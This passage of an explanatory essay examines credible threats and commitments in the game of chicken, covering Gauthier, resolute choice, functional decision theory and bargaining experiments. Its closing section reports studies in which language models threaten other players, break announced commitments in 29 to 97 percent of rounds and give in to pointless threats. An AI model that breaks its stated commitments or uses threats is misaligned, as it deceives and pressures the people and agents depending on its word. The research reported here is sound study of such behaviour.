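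By Gauthier's test, the farmer should keep her word if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never given it. It does, because exchanging help is better for her than harvesting alone. By the same test, the person in the toxin puzzle should drink, since getting both a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

A failed threat doesn't pass this test. If Ana goes straight, she gets −10, whereas if she had never made the threat, she would have swerved and got −1. The failure also shows her that making the threat was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed. When the neighbour arrives to help, the farmer learns that her promise worked. She is keeping her promise in return for a benefit she has received, whereas Ana's threat has gained her nothing.

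Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut, yet be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliating. Suppose Ana meets many drivers, and her threat gets her 0 instead of −1 with each one who gives way. Going straight at a driver who doesn't give way leaves her 9 worse off than swerving. By Gauthier's test, she should do it only if the policy has brought or will bring her more than nine successful bargains. If a crash were worth −1,000, she would need more than 999.

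He calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy could gain. A rational agent would not carry out such a threat, so she cannot sincerely make it, even if making it would benefit her.

Over a long series of meetings, this test gives nearly the same answer as the updateless argument. If fewer than one negotiation in ten fails, Ana can expect more than nine successes for every failure. But in a single meeting where bargaining has failed, a driver who follows Gauthier's later view swerves because of that failure, while an updateless driver still goes straight because failure was unlikely beforehand.

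The later view also has a drawback, because it rules out some useful promises. Suppose the farmer gets 5 by working alone. Exchanging help would give her an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, for an average of 6.4. Her neighbour gets 9 by working alone and 10 if she is certain to return his help. If she will return it only when doing so benefits her, he averages 8, so he refuses. He needs an unconditional promise, but she can't sincerely make one because she would break it if she were unlucky, so she gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

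A general policy of keeping risky promises could solve this if she made enough such promises. Gauthier conceded that no account of rationality can guarantee the best result as judged from every point in time.

### Keeping to a plan or planning around oneself

Theorists of choice over time distinguish two ways to handle such conflicts. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want at each later stage and considers only plans she will then be willing to carry out. This applies the standard of subgame perfection to one person's plans. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

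Suppose talks fail 5% of the time and Ben's fallback is to go straight. If Ana is sophisticated, she knows she would swerve after a breakdown, so she can't rely on a threat alone and gets −1. If she fits a device that locks her steering when talks fail, she averages −0.5, so the device is worth 0.5 to her. If she is resolute, she gets the same −0.5 without the device, provided Ben can tell she is resolute.

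The resolute driver and the driver with the device crash equally often, but the resolute driver can still swerve at the last moment and chooses not to.

Gauthier compares two ways of winning the million dollars in the toxin puzzle. One is to have someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth that will deliver the toxin at the right time. Almost everyone would agree that the money is worth an unpleasant night. The other, which Gauthier thinks is better, is simply to make up your mind to drink. A sophisticated chooser would reply that she can't make up her mind to do something that she expects to have good reason to avoid. The comparison shows that being resolute is worth money, but not that drinking the toxin is rational once the money is in the bank.

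### The charge that FDT accepts known losses

The same dispute returned when Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain nothing similar will happen again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail.

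The philosopher William MacAskill devised a more extreme case, called Bomb, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a LessWrong post, revises it. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one will cover your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only because it predicted that you would take the right one. Its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

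An FDT agent takes the left box and dies. Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box almost always avoids both the cleaning and death, so it is the better policy unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning.

Defenders reply that FDT agents rarely meet such losses. The predictor who moves first in chicken, and is right 99% of the time, shows what this means:

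| Ana's disposition | If he goes straight | If he swerves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve if he goes straight | −1 (99% of meetings) | +1 (1%) | −0.98 |
| Go straight regardless | −10 (1% of meetings) | +1 (99%) | +0.89 |

Among drivers who see the same thing, one who is willing to swerve always does at least as well as one who never swerves. But the driver who never swerves does much better on average across all meetings, because the predictor usually gives way to her.

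In replies to comments on his post, Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, though he accepted that he couldn't prove this. Each side's measure assumes part of its own answer, because averaging over all meetings treats the ones Ana isn't in as relevant to what she should do now, while comparing only drivers in the same position treats them as irrelevant.

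The defence that FDT agents rarely face these losses also doesn't cover every case. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even if he is miserable. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent would have children and be miserable, while a CDT agent would not. A commenter argued that the story is contradictory if every ancestor reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he meant the link to be likely, not certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

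Another defence is that the person choosing may not know she will suffer the loss. A reader's comment under Schwarz's post quotes one of FDT's defenders, who suggested that a person who seems to face blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is considering. Similarly, if Ben predicts Ana's choice by simulating her, the Ana who sees him go straight may be the simulation.

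Suppose she thinks she has probability *s* of being Ben's simulation and cares only about the real driver's payoff. If she is the simulation, going straight makes Ben swerve, and the real driver gets +1 instead of −1. If she is the real driver, going straight lowers her payoff by 9. She should therefore go straight if 2*s* > 9(1 − *s*), or *s* is above about 82%. This argument doesn't depend on carrying out a plan for its own sake, but it works only if Ben predicts her choice by simulating her. A stubborn driver doesn't need to simulate anyone, and Schwarz is certain that he himself is not hypothetical.

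Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about than change decision theory. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak also discourages blackmail, because refusing to pay is better by her own standards. This resembles MacIntosh's solution.

### Policy, disposition and act

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. Before the talks, Ana can ask which policy would bring her the best results. She can also ask which disposition to have, meaning what kind of driver to be. Her disposition is what influences Ben, because a policy she would abandon under pressure is only a bluff. After the talks fail, she has to decide which act to perform, and by then her act can no longer affect what he does.

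MacAskill proposes judging acts, dispositions, rules and so on separately, each by its own effects. He calls this Global CDT. In chicken, the best disposition may then be to go straight once bargaining has failed, even though the best act at that point is to swerve. This extends Lewis's answer from intentions to everything else an agent might evaluate.

The LessWrong post instead suggests that theories such as FDT are about how to bind one's future self, not about which choices are rational. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who keeps this commitment acts just as an FDT agent would. She takes the left box in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self, without having to believe that burning to death is the rational choice.

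The table shows how each view answers the three questions for a single meeting in which the talks were unlikely to fail:

| View | Is the policy of going straight useful? | Should she have the disposition? | Is it rational to go straight now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka, Lewis | Yes | Yes, even at some cost to her rationality | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Yes, but she can't sincerely adopt it | No | No |
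| MacIntosh, Schwarz | Yes | Yes, by changing what she wants | Only if she has changed |
| FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment theory | Yes | Yes | No, but she does it anyway |

On each view, the policy would be useful if Ana could adopt it and Ben could recognise it. The views differ mainly on whether the act of going straight is rational. This may matter little to an engineer designing an agent, because an agent built to go straight after bargaining fails will do so whether or not philosophers call the act rational. It matters more to an agent who can still reconsider with the other car in sight.

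Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought it was too early to say that people should force their future selves to be irrational, because there might be a more elegant account in which they should do what is rational at all times. The post's author replied that rationality might have two sides, one about decisions and the other about commitments. The author also says in a footnote that the proposal ultimately fails, because a full justification can't avoid metaphysical questions such as whether the scene in front of the agent is real.

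Commitment theory also faces a practical problem. The author admits that nobody knows whether a person could keep the great commitment when her life was at stake. If she couldn't, a good predictor would know that, and the commitment would not protect her.

The commitment also has to specify a policy. One reader wondered whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 of every $10 in the ultimatum game, a policy that makes money only against an opponent who adapts to it. Even if loyalty to her past self gives Ana a reason to keep her policy, it doesn't determine which policy she should have chosen.

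## How often bargaining fails and what players then do

The threshold of one failure in ten applies if Ben is certain to go straight after a breakdown. Suppose instead that he does so with probability *p*, and that any agreement shares the surplus equally. Compared with swerving, a fallback of going straight then gains Ana 1 on average, but she loses 10 each time the talks fail and Ben goes straight. If *e* is again the probability that the talks fail, her average net gain is 1 − 10*ep*. Going straight is therefore the better fallback if *ep*, the chance that the talks fail and Ben then goes straight, is below 1/10. If he goes straight after four in ten breakdowns, for example, it is better as long as fewer than a quarter of her negotiations fail.

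Economists have built models of why talks fail, which bear on *e*. Experiments on chicken bear mainly on *p*.

### Commitments that may not hold

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's idea that bargainers try to bind themselves. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, uses a simplified version:

1. Two players each demand a share of $1. If the demands are compatible, each player gets that share plus half of anything left over.
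2. If the demands add up to more than $1, each player learns what backing down would cost. With probability *q* the cost is more than $1, so the player will never back down. Otherwise it is zero.
3. Each player then sticks to the demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

In Crawford's model the players learn only their own costs. Dutta also studies what happens when both costs become public, as they often do in politics. His example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither side knew whom the public would support. Hazare then attracted huge crowds and would have lost credibility by backing down, so the government gave way.

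Suppose the costs become public, *q* is 0.3, and both players plan to ask for half. Ana considers asking for almost everything instead. With probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, she can't back down and Ben can, so she gets nearly $1. With probability 0.7, she can back down, and she gets at least the half that Ben's demand leaves her. Her average is at least 0.21 + 0.35 = $0.56, which is more than $0.50, so she asks for almost everything. If Ben does the same, the talks fail when neither can back down, which has probability *q*², or 9%.

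This gamble is worthwhile whenever *q* is below 1/2, and Dutta proves that every equilibrium then carries some risk of failure, because binding commitments are rare enough that each player expects the other to be able to give way. When *q* is above 1/2, some equilibria guarantee agreement, but there is also one in which both players ask for too much. In that equilibrium, they almost always end up with nothing as *q* approaches 1.

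They can lose so often only because failure is no worse for them than giving the other side everything. In chicken, failure is much worse than giving in. Under the standard payoffs, demanding a certain win instead of a fair coin toss is worthwhile only if *q*(1 − *q*) is more than 10*q*², which means *q* is below 1/11. If both drivers demand a certain win, each averages −10*q*², so either would do better by giving in once *q*² is above 1/10. A destructive crash therefore makes failure rarer without eliminating it.

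The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. They assumed that each commitment succeeds with a fixed probability, and found that both players demand everything and sometimes fail to agree. Dutta shows that this result depends heavily on that assumption. If backing down can cost any amount, a greedy demand makes the other player more likely to hold out, because accepting it leaves them with less. When both players face the same cost and observe it with a slight error, the greedier one has to back down, so each wants to ask for less than the other and bargaining no longer fails. When their costs are independent, bargaining also stops failing if high costs are at least as likely as they would be if every cost were equally likely.

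Failure also matters less if the players can try again. In the model in Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, they can make new demands after each failed round. They always agree in the end, and they agree at once if they never follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate. In chicken, though, the players may not get another chance after the first failure.

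### Stubborn and yielding opponents

In another group of models, players don't know whether their opponent is obstinate and will never lower a demand. Abreu and Gul showed in 2000 that any chance of obstinacy can delay agreement because, as in Abreu and Pearce's model, rational players imitate obstinate ones. Players do better when others think they are more likely to be obstinate, so they have a reason to encourage that belief. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel later found that having a good alternative to agreement can cancel these effects.

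Bargaining can also fail because a player might be facing someone who will give in. Kambe (2013), in *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, adds a type of player who gives in as soon as the demands clash. If nobody gives in, both players pay a fixed cost to start formal bargaining, where the more modest demand sets the terms.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $1. Ana makes the first demand, and there is one chance in ten that she is a pushover who would accept a share of zero. Formal bargaining costs each player 3 cents. In Kambe's equilibrium, Ana asks for about 53 cents and Ben asks for the whole dollar. If she is a pushover, she gives in and he gets the dollar. Otherwise they go on to formal bargaining, and he gets the remaining 47 cents minus the cost, or about 44 cents. He averages about 50 cents, compared with 48.5 if she were certainly not a pushover.

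So a 10% chance of a pushover causes the opening demands to clash every time and sends 90% of negotiations to the costly second stage. Ben takes this risk only because formal bargaining costs so little. If it cost each player more than about 5 cents, they would make compatible demands at the start. The order of play matters too. If only the second player might be a pushover, and the chance is below one half, the first player doesn't raise her demand, because an opponent who wasn't a pushover could undercut it.

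Talks can also fail when one side can't see exactly what the other is asking for. Suppose Ana drafts a long contract that Ben can only skim. If he always signed, she would slip in worse terms, so he has to refuse sometimes. The talks can fail this way even if Ana and Ben know each other's preferences perfectly and could have shared the gains from a deal.

Rasmusen (2020) uses a simpler model, which assumes that the tougher either player chooses to be, the more likely bargaining is to break down. Two similar players end up with equal shares, and a player who is more averse to risk gets less.

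None of these models gives a realistic figure for *e*, because each depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as the share of pushovers. But they do show that *e* depends on how the players bargain, so the failure rate among people who make mild demands is a poor guide to the rate Ana would face if she and Ben both adopted a harsh fallback.

### Threats and reputations in the laboratory

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, tested whether talk helps people avoid a crash. Their subjects, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played chicken for ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. Each player got 70 points if both swerved and 40 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that player got 80 and the other got 50. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning $1.

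One group knew nothing about their opponents. In a second group, one player in each pair first sent a message announcing a move but was free to make a different one. In a third group, one player in each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round. The totals imply that both players went straight in 22.5% of meetings in the first group, 17% in the second and about 15% in the third.

Announcing "straight" was not an effective threat. Players who received this message went straight 70% of the time, compared with 38% after a message announcing "swerve". With only four sessions, the difference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Schelling's account of a successful threat predicts. Senders of the threat often bluffed, going straight only 43% of the time. With these payoffs, swerving is the better reply only if the opponent goes straight more than half the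 time, so receivers did slightly better by ignoring the threat.

A record of going straight didn't help much either. Players who had gone straight in the previous round did so again 47% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had swerved. But opponents who could see the record swerved about equally often against both groups, 58% and 60% of the time. The argument for a harsh fallback depends on Ben offering better terms because of it. These players did not respond that way to words or to a single past action, though neither is as convincing as a missing steering wheel.

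Threats can also change the person who makes them. In an experiment by Walter and a colleague, players defended a position against possible entrants, much as Selten's chain store did. Costless threats deterred entrants in the early rounds, and defenders became more eager to fight after making them. If the same thing happened on the road, Ana's bare threat would become more credible once she made it, but a failed negotiation would be more dangerous.

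### Would people obey the coin?

Ten years later, Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested something close to the fair coin toss with 192 subjects. Players got 7 each if both swerved and 0 each if both went straight. If only one went straight, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Everyone played 20 rounds without advice and 20 in which a computer privately recommended a move to each player. The subjects knew how the computer chose its recommendations and were free to ignore them.

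In one version, the computer picked one player at random to go straight and told the other to swerve. No one would have crashed if both players had always obeyed, but both obeyed in only 45% of meetings. Players told to swerve did so 78% of the time, while those told to go straight did so only 57% of the time, even though they knew the computer had told their opponent to swerve.

| Experiment and condition | Both went straight |
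|---|---|
| 2000, no information | 22.5% |
| 2000, one player announces a move | 17% |
| 2000, one player sees the other's last move | 15% |
| 2010, no recommendations | 15.9% |
| 2010, coin toss | 11.3% |
| 2010, computer tells both to go straight one time in five | 19.2% |

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, studied why people disobey recommendations. Their subjects were reluctant to follow some recommendations when they played other people, but followed them when they played robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. This suggests that they had disobeyed because they doubted that the other player would obey, not because they objected to unequal payoffs. Ana and Ben would have less reason for doubt, since they would have agreed to the coin toss themselves.

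Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared public and private recommendations in a game of chicken. Both kinds gave players the same expected payoffs in equilibrium, but the rate at which players followed them varied significantly.

### Cheap crashes

Crashing was a minor setback in these experiments. Under the standard payoffs, crashing instead of swerving alone lowers a driver's payoff by 9, which is 4.5 times what the driver would gain by winning instead of swerving alone. That ratio was one half in the 2010 experiment and one third in the 2000 experiment, where crashing instead of yielding cost a player ten cents on average.

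The mixed equilibrium allows for this difference. It predicts a crash in 25% of meetings in the 2000 experiment and 16% in the 2010 experiment, close to the observed rates of 22.5% and 15.9% without messages or advice. If drivers followed it equally closely under the standard payoffs, they would crash in only 1% of breakdowns, and *p* would be 1/10. A fallback of going straight would then be worthwhile however often the talks failed.

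That extrapolation would be risky, because play without advice in the 2010 experiment settled near the mixed equilibrium in only 7 of 16 sessions. In the other nine, it was closer to an equilibrium in which one side yields. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* found that the matching rule alone can make this difference. When the experimenters matched players within one group, play was close to the mixed equilibrium. When they split the same people into two groups and matched them across groups in the same game, play moved towards one group yielding to the other.

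*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021) also found that play was close to one side yielding in some versions of its chicken experiment, while in others the players cooperated by both swerving. Ana therefore can't take *p* from a laboratory unless she knows which version resembles her own situation. If she expects Ben to go straight one time in ten and he does so half the time, going straight after a breakdown gives her an average of −4.5 instead of the −0.5 she expected.

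Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) measured failed bargaining more directly. In their experiment, a rising power makes an offer to a declining one, which accepts it or goes to war. This happens in two stages, and the rising power becomes stronger in between. People fought fewer wars when this shift in power was small, when the rising power could commit itself, and when the players could communicate or met repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated war if the first offer was large enough. This supports the view that people avoid costly breakdowns, but only when the proposer is also generous, unlike a driver who uses the threat of a crash to impose harsher terms.

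### Language models

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in similar games. Both models swerved in 77% of chicken games, while both cooperated in only 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. The severity of a crash seems to have deterred models that often defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The remaining 23% of chicken games include one-sided wins as well as crashes, so the crash rate must be below 23%.

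Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models how similar they were to their opponents, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, much as EDT would recommend. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that the other player's choice was beyond its control, as in CDT. In chicken, the similarity score affected the models' choices mainly when it was low. Some models also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when the score came from random coin tosses, so an opponent might be able to manipulate them by falsely claiming to be similar.

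Models also make threats and promises. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* includes a transcript of three-player chicken in which one model warns another that the other two players will go straight unless it commits to giving way. One transcript can't show how common such threats are or how often models carry them out.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their announced commitments over ten rounds of several games. The closest to chicken was the volunteer's dilemma, in which each player would rather someone else volunteer, but all suffer if nobody does. When every player in a group was the same model, a GPT model broke its commitments 29% of the time, a Claude model 62% and a Llama model 66%. In another game, where diners choose what to order, the GPT model's rate was 97%. A model's record in one game is therefore weak evidence of whether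 it will keep its commitments in chicken.

The study of surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues tested how models respond to threats. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim suspends an advertising campaign. If a model gives in to such threats, anyone could exploit it without having to find a way to hurt it.

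The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to discourage them from giving in to pointless threats. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the rates in the main experiment therefore partly reflect the instructions. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. To learn how a current AI system would respond to a threat, a driver would have to test that system with the instructions it would actually follow.
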